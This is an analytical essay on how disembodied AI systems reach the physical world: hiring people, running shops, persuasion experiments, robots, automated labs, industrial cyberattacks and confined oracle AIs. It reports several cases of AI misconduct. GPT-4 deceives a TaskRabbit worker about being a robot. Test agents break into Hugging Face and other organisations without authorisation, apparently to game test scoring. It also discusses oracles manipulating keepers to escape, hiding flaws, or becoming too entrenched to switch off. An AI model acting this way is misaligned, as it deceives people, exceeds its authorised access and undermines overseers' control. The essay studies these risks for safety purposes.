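An AI that falls short of a remote worker in some ways may still do things that the worker would not. One Useful Thing reports that Fable 5.2, when told to launch a business that would need twenty minutes of a person's time a month, considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter for equipment salespeople about planned park and water projects. It read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to write the first issues. Few people with a laptop would have read that much, though it is unclear whether anybody will pay for the newsletter.

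## Whether people carry out an AI's requests

Unlike the agent with the newsletter, which needs only readers, an agent told to get a table built needs someone to build it. Joiners regularly do this for strangers, but it is less obvious that they would do it for an AI, or that an AI could arrange the work without unacknowledged human help. Popular stories about AI systems hiring people often leave out the staff who opened the accounts and carried the boxes.

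### Paid errands

The first famous case comes from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. The Alignment Research Center was testing whether the model could acquire resources by itself. To get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out, GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. The worker asked, half joking, whether the customer was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

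GPT-4 made up the excuse without help, but it did little else on its own. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell read the Center's fuller account and pointed out that a staff member had suggested TaskRabbit, and had operated the website because the model couldn't browse. The physical result was a few clicks. Current agents can use such a site themselves, so the test is mostly of historical interest, but it shows that someone can suspect the customer is a program, ask about it, and still do the job.

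An AI doesn't need an excuse to hire people on RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026. Its home page, *Hire humans for any task*, invites customers to "Give your AI a body", and software can search for workers, post tasks and release payments without anyone opening a browser. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) describes the tasks as small and sometimes strange, such as checking that a shop's address exists or holding up a street sign for a photograph. It also notes that the AI agent hiring the worker usually works for a company or developer who connected it to the platform.

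According to the platform, more than 776,000 people had signed up by the time JURIST wrote about it. The home page now advertises 787,000 profiles but no number of completed jobs. Signing up takes a few minutes and involves no commitment, so these figures measure curiosity at least as much as willingness to work.

There is much less evidence on actual jobs. For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected the 303 listings publicly visible on 20 February, when the platform claimed 539,000 registered workers. The listings offered 12,049 places and had attracted 50,953 applications, but customers had filled only 295 places. Most of the filled places were in nine listings, which were mainly for social-media promotion.

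Of the 303 listings, 37 had the status "completed", and 35 of these recorded no worker. Customers can close a listing by hand, so "completed" may only mean that somebody closed it. One of the researchers also tried a job that involved following an Instagram page and sending a screenshot as proof, but nobody accepted the application or paid for the work.

Registered workers outnumbered listings by well over a thousand to one. At least for small, lawful errands, plenty of people were willing to take orders from a program, but too few customers had money and tasks for them.

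It is also hard to tell how many of the customers were AI systems. Mehta and Deshkumar found that 99 of the listings came through channels meant for software, but a person can use those channels too. The platform's label for customer type didn't help, because it was "human" for all 99.

In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) repeated the exercise on 31 May with 981 listings, all but one from RentAHuman. Customers had already cancelled 531. YeckehZaare then removed advertisements and other posts that didn't ask anyone to do anything. Of the 779 listings left, 72 had a label that linked the customer to an agent or a bot.

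Three-quarters of those 72 listings were for action in the physical world, compared with 45% of the listings labelled as human. More of them also included a request for photographs as proof (57% against 35%), which makes sense for a customer who cannot check the work in person. But the 72 listings came from only 20 names, and many were for the same sort of research fieldwork. YeckehZaare also warns that the labels don't establish who designed or controlled a task.

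In at least one job that reporters followed, people helped run the bot. Futurism's *Liberation Day* reports that a bot called Klawfman hired a content creator to free a lobster. He sent footage of it on the ocean floor, then complained that he had worked for two days without being paid. The bot wrote that $270 had left escrow, and its human handlers said they had sent the money. A lobster did return to the sea, but Futurism concludes that none of this was strictly automated, so it is unclear how much of the idea or the planning came from the bot.

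Reece Rogers, a WIRED reporter, offered to work for $5 an hour on the site and heard from no bots. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* reports that he then applied for jobs himself. An agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing materials to Anthropic's office. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours, which put him off. He then accepted a job putting up flyers, but when he took a taxi to collect them, they weren't ready. After two days he had earned nothing, and every task had been advertising for an AI start-up.

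### Shops and their staff

An AI running a shop needs people to keep helping it day after day. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers in the office chat.

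The agent could ask for physical help through a message tool that worked like email. People from Andon Labs then stocked the fridge. They also acted as the wholesaler, though the agent had no way of knowing this. Snacks, drinks and many tungsten cubes reached the office. However, the suppliers and labourers were the people running the experiment, so their cooperation is no evidence of how strangers would respond.

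The shop lost money. Claudius sold metal cubes for less than they cost, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and did not act on an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks available online for $15. It once announced that it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees replied that a language model could not do this.

Anthropic reported in December 2025 that newer models with better tools had mostly stopped losing money, and that the project had spread to its offices in New York and London. The same month, *The Wall Street Journal* described a similar machine in its newsroom. Journalists talked its AI agent into giving everything away, and the agent approved buying a PlayStation 5 and a live fish. Here humans persuaded the AI to act against its owner's interests, the reverse of the usual concern about AI persuasion.

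In 2026, Andon Labs gave an AI agent called Luna a physical shop to run in San Francisco. According to the company, Luna chose the goods, found painters and directed them by phone, then advertised for shop assistants, interviewed applicants and decided whom to hire. The physical results were painted walls, stocked shelves and staff behind a counter.

Andon Labs signed the lease, supplied the money and is formally the assistants' employer. Luna used its own skill but relied on the company's standing, as a purchasing clerk does. The painters and assistants dealt with a program but could rely on a company to pay them. Their willingness to work is good evidence that people will take instructions from an AI backed by a solvent business. An AI without that backing would have to find people who were less careful about getting paid.

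### Gatherings

*How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?* gives two early examples of AI systems that physically coordinated groups of people. One is a storytelling event in San Francisco in June 2025. It came out of the AI Village, a public experiment in which several companies' models work together on a shared goal. The organisers had asked the agents to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person.

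The agents wrote an interactive story, made slides and a sign-up form, and chose a public park for the event. They also wasted time on contacts and a budget that did not exist. The project's organizers had provided the computers and accounts, and members of the public offered advice in a chat window. A volunteer hosted the event, and about two dozen people came.

The agents did most of the planning. Most guests knew that AI systems had invited them, which was presumably why many came, and a second such event would be less of a novelty. People in the park only had to listen to a story and vote on what happened next.

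The other example is the Dublin Halloween parade. On 31 October 2024 a crowd, estimated at between hundreds and thousands of people, lined O'Connell Street to watch a parade that nobody had organised, and the police eventually asked everyone to go home. Many people had read about the parade on a website that lists Halloween events, and others had seen posts on social media.

The website's owner, who ran it from Pakistan, told reporters that his staff had listed the parade by mistake and that they used AI to help write their pages. He had reason to make the listing sound innocent, but nothing in the reporting suggests that an AI system decided to announce a parade or published the page by itself. If the owner's account is right, the AI at most helped with the wording. People ran the site, search engines made the page easy to find, and readers passed it on.

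The parade is therefore an example of a website's error rather than an AI's action, and the claim that a language model caused it is too strong. It is still a useful example of how little some requests need for people to follow them. The street troupe named on the page was real and known for such parades, the date was plausible, and going to see it took little money or effort. A false page that asked readers to bring money and equipment would have drawn a much smaller crowd.

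### Persuasion under test

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested whether an AI is better than a person at getting people to agree. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 typed conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes with a person or an AI, and rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to.

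The researchers gave most of the human persuaders strong incentives, including prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how many points further the AI systems shifted opinion than each group did.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly recruited online workers | None | 8.2 |
| 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | About three hours of practice in the tournament | 5.6 |
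| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | Chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid research | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Saw the issues a week in advance | 5.9 |

Forty-three of the debaters then spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place, but they were still about four points behind. The gap disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write messages of human length at human speed. Without this limit, it wrote nearly 300 words per reply in under a second and made about three times as many checkable claims per conversation as it did with the limit. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive.

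Changing someone's opinion about policy has no physical effect by itself, so the fourth experiment measured donations. Participants had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The average donation was 21.3 pence higher after talking to the AI than after a chat about something unrelated, more than three times the canvassers' increase of 6.6 pence.

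Much of the difference came from larger gifts. The share of people who gave anything was only six percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers. The AI wrote the messages, but Hackenburg and colleagues had chosen its strategy, built the website, and paid people to take part. The participants gave away a few pence that they had received less than an hour earlier.

Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about small stakes applies here, since the £1 windfall is even less than the £20 bonus they had in mind. The experiment is strong evidence that current models can out-argue skilled people in writing, but weak evidence that anyone would lend an AI their passport, because refusing to lend a passport is much less awkward than refusing to give 30 pence to sick children.

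The effects also faded. In a follow-up in September 2026, after a median of ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. People who received another £1 about four and a half months after the donation experiment did not give detectably more if they had talked to the AI. This fading hardly matters if an AI needs one parcel carried the same day, but it matters a good deal if the AI needs the same courier to stay loyal for a year, as the gang leaders in São Paulo needed their members to.

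### Attachment

Some people come back to an AI without being persuaded again because they are fond of it. In August 2025 OpenAI introduced GPT-5 and removed its older model GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested online, some writing as if they had lost a friend, and within days OpenAI restored the old model for paying customers. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?* says the reaction surprised various OpenAI researchers.

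OpenAI's training had led GPT-4o to talk to its users warmly, often to the point of flattery. As far as anyone knows, the model did not organise the campaign. People wrote the complaints, and OpenAI's managers made the decision. As a result, some computers went on running a model that its owner had tried to retire. This physical effect is modest, but it is directly relevant to the off switch, which works only if the people in charge of it are willing to use it.

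Yudkowsky and Soares ask readers to imagine what a smart AI could do if it were actually trying to win supporters. Such an AI could presumably do more than GPT-4o did. But the GPT-4o protesters were asking a company to give back something they enjoyed, and typing a complaint is about as easy as giving away a few pence. Their protest doesn't show that they would have rented a workshop for GPT-4o, let alone broken the law.

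Later events also suggest limits to users' support. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026 despite a second round of protests, saying that only about 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose the model each day. That is still several hundred thousand people, and one could be enough for an AI that needed a helper. A devoted user, unlike a hired worker, doesn't need a wage, so an AI without money could still turn to one.

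### Written instructions and practised hands

A willing helper may be unable to do the job. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025, with certain safety filters switched off. The researchers gave everyone the same equipment and the same standard laboratory tasks, but no instruction beyond safety training and a short introduction to using AI. Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

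The main measure was whether a participant completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed it (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%), a difference well within what chance would produce. In the full comparison, none of the individual tasks showed a statistically significant difference either, although the AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks and generally got further before failing.

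So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit from the models. The researchers calculated that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all the tasks in a later analysis, their best estimate was that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

The result looks quite different when the work is done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology problems from about 5% to over 17%. The models evidently provided useful knowledge, and the difficulty was in applying it to hands-on work.

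One reason is probably that much practical skill is hard to put into words. A joiner can write "plane the edge until it is flat", but a beginner doesn't know how hard to press, what a blunt blade feels like or when to stop. He learns by making mistakes while an experienced joiner watches. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows movements that text can only describe.

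Beginners also can't easily tell good advice from bad, and the models in the trial often gave wrong answers on one of the tasks. Beginners don't know what to ask, either. Someone who doesn't realise that the glue has failed, for example, won't ask why. Four in ten of the people with AI access never uploaded a photograph of their work, so the models had to rely on descriptions from people who didn't know which details mattered.

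The trial is weaker evidence about today's models, which are considerably better and examine pictures and video more reliably. It also tested an assistant that waited for questions. The same beginner might do better with an AI that directed the work, asked for a photograph after every step and insisted on repeating any step that went badly. The 5.2% may not be a lasting limit, but nobody has published a comparable trial with 2026 models.

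An AI could also avoid the problem by finding an intermediary who already has the skill, just as the woman with the design for a table hires a joiner instead of teaching her neighbour carpentry. This creates a new difficulty when the project is dangerous, because a person skilled enough to do the work is usually skilled enough to recognise what it is for.

### Suspicion, refusal and identity checks

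People can refuse an AI's request for any reason, as one open-source software maintainer did when an agent offered him code. They may also take its money and not do the work. An AI cannot sue them, so its most practical protection is to withhold payment until it has seen proof, as RentAHuman's escrow system allows. But the proof is usually a photograph or message from the worker, and an AI that can't visit the site is easy to mislead.

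Suspecting that a customer is a program has so far done little to stop people from carrying out its requests. The TaskRabbit worker voiced this suspicion and carried on. Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that labelling a message as AI-generated doesn't make it less persuasive. Many people on RentAHuman applied because an AI might hire them. Odd requests, a pushy manner and doubt about getting paid seem to deter people more, and they would also deter people from working for a human stranger.

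Identity checks are a stronger obstacle because they don't depend on the mood of the person receiving the request. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes the rules that require American financial institutions to identify their customers. These rules let a bank block a payment or freeze an account. An agent that uses its owner's account passes the checks under the owner's name. Cryptocurrency can change hands without a bank, but the exchanges that convert it into ordinary money often have to identify their customers too.

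So far, agents with their own cryptocurrency have protected it poorly. Marino and Juels mention one that sent tokens worth $450,000 when it was supposed to tip somebody $100, and another that lost $100,000 to an attacker who gave it a false command. Most people also still want to be paid in ordinary money. Only 13 of the 303 listings that Mehta and Deshkumar collected gave a price in cryptocurrency.

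YeckehZaare found that 31% of the listings on RentAHuman asked workers for some proof of identity. The workers had no comparable assurance about the customer, because the labels that separate agents from humans come from users or the platform and may be wrong. Few workers appear to mind this for small errands.

An AI can respond to refusals by asking more people, which costs a program very little. Whether this helps depends on what the people who refuse do next. Suppose that each person who gets a request accepts it with probability a, reports it to somebody who then stops the project with probability b, and otherwise ignores it. If their decisions are independent, the chance that someone accepts before anyone reports it is

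a / (a + b).

The number of people contacted doesn't appear in the formula, because writing to thousands of people brings both the first helper and the first report sooner. If 1% accept and nobody reports the AI, it is certain to find a helper eventually. If 1% accept and 4% report it, it finds a helper before the first report in only 20% of attempts. At those rates, a project that needs three such helpers in succession gets all three less than once in a hundred attempts.

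The percentages are invented, and in reality many reports lead nowhere. Fraudsters who send millions of messages stay in business partly because most recipients just delete them. The formula still explains why success with harmless errands is a poor guide to success with harmful ones. A joiner who gets an order for a table has nothing to report, so b is practically zero and persistence works. For a request that would alarm most people who understood it, b may be larger than a.

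The words "who understood it" are important because, as Mehta and Deshkumar point out, a worker on such a site sees only the description of his own task, not what the customer wants it for. A courier has almost no reason to be suspicious of a sealed box, but a supplier of dangerous materials knows exactly what is in it.

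## Which machines and networks AI systems can reach

An AI that could operate the right machines itself would depend less on people's cooperation, since a motor responds to any valid command, while a supplier may ask what a customer wants with a dangerous material. Replying to the objection that AI has no body, Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a system's physical consequences depend on which actions its interfaces permit and how people constrain those actions. A robot body widens the choice of actions, but they regard it as one channel among several.

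Suppose an AI runs the heating in an office through a thermostat that accepts settings from 15 to 25 degrees. It could waste gas and make the occupants uncomfortable, but even a cleverer AI could do little more. If an engineer gave it direct control of the boiler, it could do more damage. A mechanical safety valve would still open if the pressure got too high, because no software controls it.

An AI may fail to get a physical result from a machine because the hardware can't produce it or because the AI lacks the skill or permission. The distinction matters for predictions because these obstacles change at different speeds. A factory may keep the same hardware for decades, while an AI's skill can improve with the next model and an owner can grant permission in a minute.

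### Robots

Many recent robots use two models. A language model produces a plan, such as going to the kitchen and picking up a cup. A *vision-language-action model* then turns camera images and an instruction into movements of the robot's joints.

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested only how well a language model could plan for a robot. The small wheeled robot could already map a building and avoid obstacles, so the model only had to choose commands such as driving forward, taking a photograph or messaging a member of staff. To deliver butter to a customer, the model had to find the parcels by the entrance, work out which one contained butter, notice that the customer had moved, and wait until the customer confirmed taking the butter.

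Three people did the same tasks through a web page that gave them the same commands as the models. Without knowing the tasks or the building's layout in advance, they succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 40% for the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. No model ever detected that the customer had moved.

This is an unusually direct test of the argument from equivalence, because the people and the AI had the same interface. The people succeeded, so the robot was good enough for the job and the models were limited by their own lack of skill. But the test was small, with five attempts per model at each task, and the models all date from 2025.

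Some failures occurred because the models misunderstood the robot's body. Models drove it down stairs until the researchers told them it had wheels. Even then, one model drove it over the edge of some stairs while moving closer to photograph them for a warning. Llama 4 Maverick sometimes refused to fetch the butter because it had no arms, although its instructions described the robot and the task didn't require arms.

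AI models have improved very quickly at programming unfamiliar robots. In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), eight employees with little robotics experience tried to make robot dogs fetch beach balls. The four who could use Claude took about half as long as the other four on the tasks both teams completed. Their biggest advantage was in connecting a computer to the robot. The other team read bad advice online, gave up on the easiest method, and needed a hint from the organisers. Neither team got its dog to retrieve the ball by itself.

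In the second phase of *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 do most of the programming of a robot dog on its own. Opus 4.7 took less than ten minutes on the four tasks that both human teams had completed earlier. The team without Claude had taken 361 minutes on those tasks, and the team with Claude had taken 181. Opus 4.7 still could not get the dog to fetch a ball, because it moved the dog behind the ball correctly but then knocked the ball about with too little control.

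Skill was again the limit, since a researcher who knew more about robotics wrote a working program for the same robot. Opus 4.7 also needed someone to plug a laptop into the robot dog, type the first instruction and approve the commands. Plugging in a cable takes a few seconds, but the model could not have done it, and the person approving the commands could have ended the exercise by refusing one.

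How well a model controls a robot also depends heavily on what the interface lets it control. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models with several robots, mostly in simulation. The table gives the best result for some of the interfaces.

| What the model controlled | Best result |
|---|---|
| The gripper of a robot arm, guided by camera images | 5.5% of kitchen tasks completed |
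| The same arm, with a cursor the model could move to learn which object was there and how far away it was | 32% of a sample of ten tasks, up from 6% without the cursor |
| The joints of a humanoid robot lying on the floor | No model ever got it to stand up |
| A robot dog, through a program that already knew how to walk | 54 out of 100 on eleven navigation tasks |

The cursor raised the success rate about fivefold without making the model more intelligent or the arm more capable. This supports Bennett's warning that a program's score in one setup is a poor guide to its performance in another. Berman and colleagues conclude that safety tests should evaluate a model together with its level of access, because a model that looks harmless by itself may perform much better with an ordinary robot controller.

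Current models are also too slow to keep a legged robot balanced by controlling its joints directly. That takes about 83 corrections a second, and the models produce less than one every two seconds, even without lengthy reasoning. Berman and colleagues paused their simulated robots while the model chose its next action, but a real robot would have fallen over. A model can partly avoid the problem by writing a program that makes the corrections. The best of these programs kept a simulated robot dog balanced for nearly two seconds, the longest period the researchers tried to measure.

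A robot arm bolted to a bench cannot fall over, so a slow model can control it. Laboratories and light manufacturing are therefore the more plausible places for a language model to handle objects directly.

The researchers also let models steer a real robot dog around an office. No model completed a loop of the corridors, usually because it missed a turning or mistakenly treated one as already taken. Opus 4.6 misjudged a small bin as safely off to one side and walked the dog into it, and the dog dragged the bin by one leg until somebody stopped it. Grok 4.1 Fast, which was looking for a table, saw its reflection in a glass door and headed for the door.

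Newer models would probably do better. In Robocurve's tests in September 2026, Fable 5.1 completed over 40% of its trials with a pair of real robot arms, and GPT-6 Astra completed over 60%. These tasks were different from the ones behind the 5.5% figure, so we can't measure the improvement by comparing the results, but that figure is no longer a good guide to the best models.

Models that companies train specifically for robots are more capable still, though their abilities are uneven. Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2* gives Google DeepMind's own results for a model the company released in July 2026. A humanoid robot using the model succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb, 36% of attempts to screw one in, and 44% of attempts to close a rubbish bag. With a different pair of hands, it picked up 68% of objects from a table and 46% from the floor. ETV Bharat's *Gemini Robotics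 2* (2026) reports that Google also wanted the robot to move faster.

The next version, Gemini Robotics 2.5, came out in November. According to Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026), humanoid robots using it worked on active Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. They took loose parts out of containers and arranged them on trays in the order each car needed them, with a 96% success rate.

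This is Google's figure, and it describes one repetitive job that the companies chose and trained the robots to do. A robot that fails four times in a hundred still needs someone nearby to sort out the trays. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots* reports that Kanishka Rao, a director at the company, expects the last 4% to be difficult. His colleague Carolina Parada said developers have to choose between very high accuracy at particular jobs and competence at many. A joiner's workshop needs both, since each table is a little different and a badly cut leg wastes timber.

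Permission also limits which machines AI systems can reach, because Google has so far given the new model only to partners such as the robot makers Apptronik and Boston Dynamics. Each partner decides where its robots work, and a factory can decide which tools they may pick up.

Developers also try to make the models refuse dangerous requests. UA.News reports that Google released a set of 1,500 prompts to test whether people can get a robot to do something harmful. Google reports a safety rate of 98.8% when the system uses its Gemini 4 Argon model. If that rate covers the whole set, about 18 of the prompts worked. The rate helps show how easily a person could misuse a robot, but it doesn't measure what the robot would do if the model itself had a harmful aim.

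Most robots are much simpler than these. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in use in 2024. Many are stronger and more accurate than any humanoid, but a typical one is fixed to the floor and repeats a single operation. An AI that took control of a welding robot in a car factory could ruin cars and might injure someone standing too close. It couldn't send the robot to another building or make it do useful work with timber.

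### Laboratories and industrial plants

An automated laboratory suits an AI better than a kitchen does, because its engineers have put everything where a machine can find it. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that they had connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's laboratory and asked it to make a common test protein more cheaply. The model designed a batch of experiments, the laboratory's machines carried them out, and the model used the results to design the next batch. After six rounds and more than 36,000 different mixtures, the protein cost 40% less to make than with the best earlier method.

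This is one of the clearest examples of an AI producing many physical results without a person carrying out each experiment. The beginners in the 2026 laboratory trial failed mostly at the handling, which Ginkgo's machines already did well. People still prepared and loaded the materials, and a separate program checked that the machines could perform each experiment before it began.

The hardware and GPT-5's skill were therefore adequate for the task, and its permissions limited what it could do. It could vary the mixture, but it couldn't decide that the laboratory should make something else. It also worked on only one protein with one well-understood method, so the 40% figure is weak evidence of how an AI would do in a laboratory that nobody had prepared for it.

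Power stations, waterworks and chemical plants also contain thousands of pumps, valves and switches that take commands from computers, so an AI would need no robot to operate them. The obstacles are getting access to those computers and understanding the process well enough to have the intended effect.

In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had models attempt a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial site. The best models available by February 2026 completed between one and two steps on average, and no attempt got past the third. By May, the Institute had found that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in some attempts.

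Lack of skill clearly limited the models in February, but much less so three months later. Unlike at a real site, nobody was watching for the attack or trying to stop it, which made the attack easier. A real plant may also have mechanical safety devices like the valve on the boiler. The tests are good evidence that the best models can now carry out long attacks on networks that include industrial equipment, but weaker evidence that they could damage a particular plant, which may be quite different from the simulation.

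People have already used code to break machinery. Stuxnet, a malicious program that security researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz without anyone having to touch them. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that Iran had to replace about 1,000 centrifuges. Most analysts think the United States and Israel wrote the program together, although neither government has confirmed this.

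Stuxnet proved that software can do physical harm, but it is a poor example of what one person can do with a laptop. Its developers apparently had years to work, a large team and detailed knowledge of the equipment at Natanz. An AI equal to one good programmer would start with none of these. The damage was also temporary, and Iran went on enriching uranium.

### What agents can reach over a network

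Many owners give an AI a browser, but few connect one to physical equipment such as a centrifuge. ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in 2025, is typical of consumer agents. It has a browser and a code terminal, and users can connect it to services such as their email and calendar. OpenAI designed it to ask permission before it does something with real consequences, such as making a purchase. Programmers often give their agents access to a terminal on the programmers' own computers. Several payment companies now let agents pay for things, usually within limits the customer sets.

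With these tools, an agent can do most of what the woman did to get her kettle. It can reach shops through the browser, email joiners and couriers, and pay people through the payment service. A terminal is harder to assess because it can affect whatever the computer is connected to. In Project Fetch, the computer Opus 4.7 used was connected to a robot dog.

An owner can easily give an agent more access than she meant to. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish what an organisation authorises a system to do from what the system can technically do. If a furniture company tells its purchasing AI to order only timber but gives it a payment card that works in any shop, the company is relying entirely on the AI to follow the rule.

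Sienicki and Sienicki add that a safety check on an agent's first day is incomplete evidence of what it can reach a year later, because its access may have grown. They also warn that human approval offers little protection unless the reviewer has enough time and information to judge each action and the power to refuse it.

In 2026 several agents reached real systems without authorisation. The largest known case was an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI concluded a week later that its own agents had probably carried it out during a test of their computer security skills. METR investigated and reported in August that the test had involved about 1,200 agents and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them.

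Anthropic disclosed similar incidents on 30 July. Anadolu Agency reported that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model had broken into the systems of three organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April. Mythos 5 had published a harmful software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic announced a fourth incident in September. Agents also reached the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, without authorisation.

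In an August test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent offered code to a real software project, and the maintainer rejected it. The agent had reached a person who controlled the project, but it couldn't change the software without his agreement.

Nearly all the effects of these incidents were digital. The agents gained access to computers, ran programs on them and, in the Hugging Face incident, sent each other tens of thousands of messages. The physical effects were mostly indirect. Engineers spent days investigating and repairing systems, and OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, which presumably reduced the use of some machines. No one has reported an agent moving a valve or injuring anyone.

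One explanation is that the agents had little reason to look for machinery, since they were working on computer security tests that targeted websites and software services. We therefore can't tell whether they would have succeeded in damaging a pump if they had tried, especially since controlling a company's equipment requires different knowledge from breaking into its servers.

These cases weaken the assumption that an AI has only the access its owner gives it. Some agents have now broken into other people's computers, as a skilled hacker would. A list of the tools an owner provided doesn't cover everything that an AI with that skill could reach.

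Narayanan and Kapoor's case for external limits on AI still holds after these incidents, and one such limit worked when the maintainer refused the code. But the incidents show that operators sometimes set the limits badly, even at companies that specialise in AI safety and know they are testing dangerous skills. Companies without that expertise, such as a small furniture company, would probably do no better.

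### Isolated systems

Disconnecting an AI from every network removes the risk that it will get into another company's computers on its own, but it can still affect the world through the operators who read its output. Scott Alexander imagines a superintelligence sealed in a cave without internet access, where only security experts can talk to it. They ask it for a cure for cancer, and it gives them the formula of a chemical. If companies mass-produce the chemical and doctors inject it into millions of people, the system will have had an enormous physical effect without breaking any rule of its confinement.

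The experts in the example carry the AI's answer out of the cave because they built the system to provide it. The AI does not have to persuade anyone to let it out.

Before the answer from the cave reached patients, regulators would require animal tests and then years of human trials. These would probably catch a chemical that poisoned its users, but they might miss a harm that took thirty years to appear. Such checks are slower and stricter than anything a timber merchant does before accepting an order, so isolation partly serves to give people time to examine the AI's output.

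*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* examines this arrangement in more detail. An *oracle* is a confined AI that has no physical manipulators and interacts with people only through text messages. The paper is mainly about superintelligence, and it describes the risk that an oracle could persuade its keepers to release it, hide a flaw in a useful invention, or become so important to the economy that nobody would dare turn it off.

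As evidence that persuasion can work, the paper cites experiments in which Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI and other people played its gatekeepers. He talked his way out in three of five attempts, which shows that a human can sometimes win such an argument by text alone. But he never published the conversations, and the gatekeepers knew they would lose only a $10 reward by releasing him. People guarding a real system would have far more reason to refuse.

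The paper nevertheless concludes that oracles are "strictly safer" than AI systems with more freedom. An AI in a well-built box can act only through its answers, so it cannot use the many methods that need equipment. The paper also favours simple physical barriers over sophisticated ones, because an AI might conceivably hack an advanced electronic lock but "couldn't kick down a wall without limbs". The objection that an AI has no body is correct on this point.

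Operators can also restrict what the oracle writes. The paper suggests allowing only the answers "yes", "no" and "undetermined", so that it would take much longer to manipulate anyone. The amount of information in one answer is at most

log₂ k bits,

where k is the number of answers the oracle can choose from. With three possible answers, this is about 1.6 bits. An ordinary text message of 160 characters contains up to 1,120 bits, so the oracle would need at least 707 answers to spell one out. If it could instead give a probability from 0.000 to 0.999, it would have 1,000 choices and would need only 113 answers.

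This calculation puts a limit on how much information an oracle can give, but not on the effect of its answers. A single "yes" contains very little information, but it could affect millions of people if the question is whether a new drug is safe. Similarly, according to the paper, the content of an oracle's answers could push human development in a certain direction even if the oracle had few possible answers.

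Checking the answers is another option. The paper recommends asking questions that people could solve themselves with enough time, then testing a random selection after the oracle has answered, so that it can't tell in advance which ones they will check. If a fraction f of its answers are wrong, the chance that n random tests find no errors is

(1 − f)ⁿ.

If one answer in a thousand is harmful, a thousand tests would miss every harmful answer about 37% of the time. This may be acceptable for weather forecasts, where one bad answer does limited damage, but not for cancer cures. Testing also works only for questions that people can answer without the oracle, which are not the ones they most need it for.

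The paper also suggests putting the same question to several different oracles that cannot communicate, so that a false answer would pass only if all of them gave it. This should work well if the systems really are different, but if their developers trained them on mostly the same text, they might make the same mistake, and the operators would take their agreement as confirmation.

These difficulties are smaller for a human-equivalent AI than for the superintelligence in the cave. If an oracle knows about as much as a good doctor, other good doctors can check its advice, and a gatekeeper who can resist a persuasive colleague has a fair chance of resisting the oracle. But such an oracle is less valuable. A hospital might prefer to hire another doctor, who can examine patients and doesn't need to be confined.

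At every level of ability, each channel that the owners close therefore reduces the AI's possible effects on the world and normally its usefulness to them. An oracle that can write only "yes" or "no" is safer than one that can write paragraphs, but it can't describe a new treatment. A purchasing AI without a network connection could tell the office manager which timber to buy, but she would have to place the orders, answer the merchant's emails and track the deliveries. She would notice some of the AI's mistakes, but she would also be doing most of the job the company bought it to do, and she might soon ask somebody to connect it.

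## Whether one person's reach could add up to catastrophe

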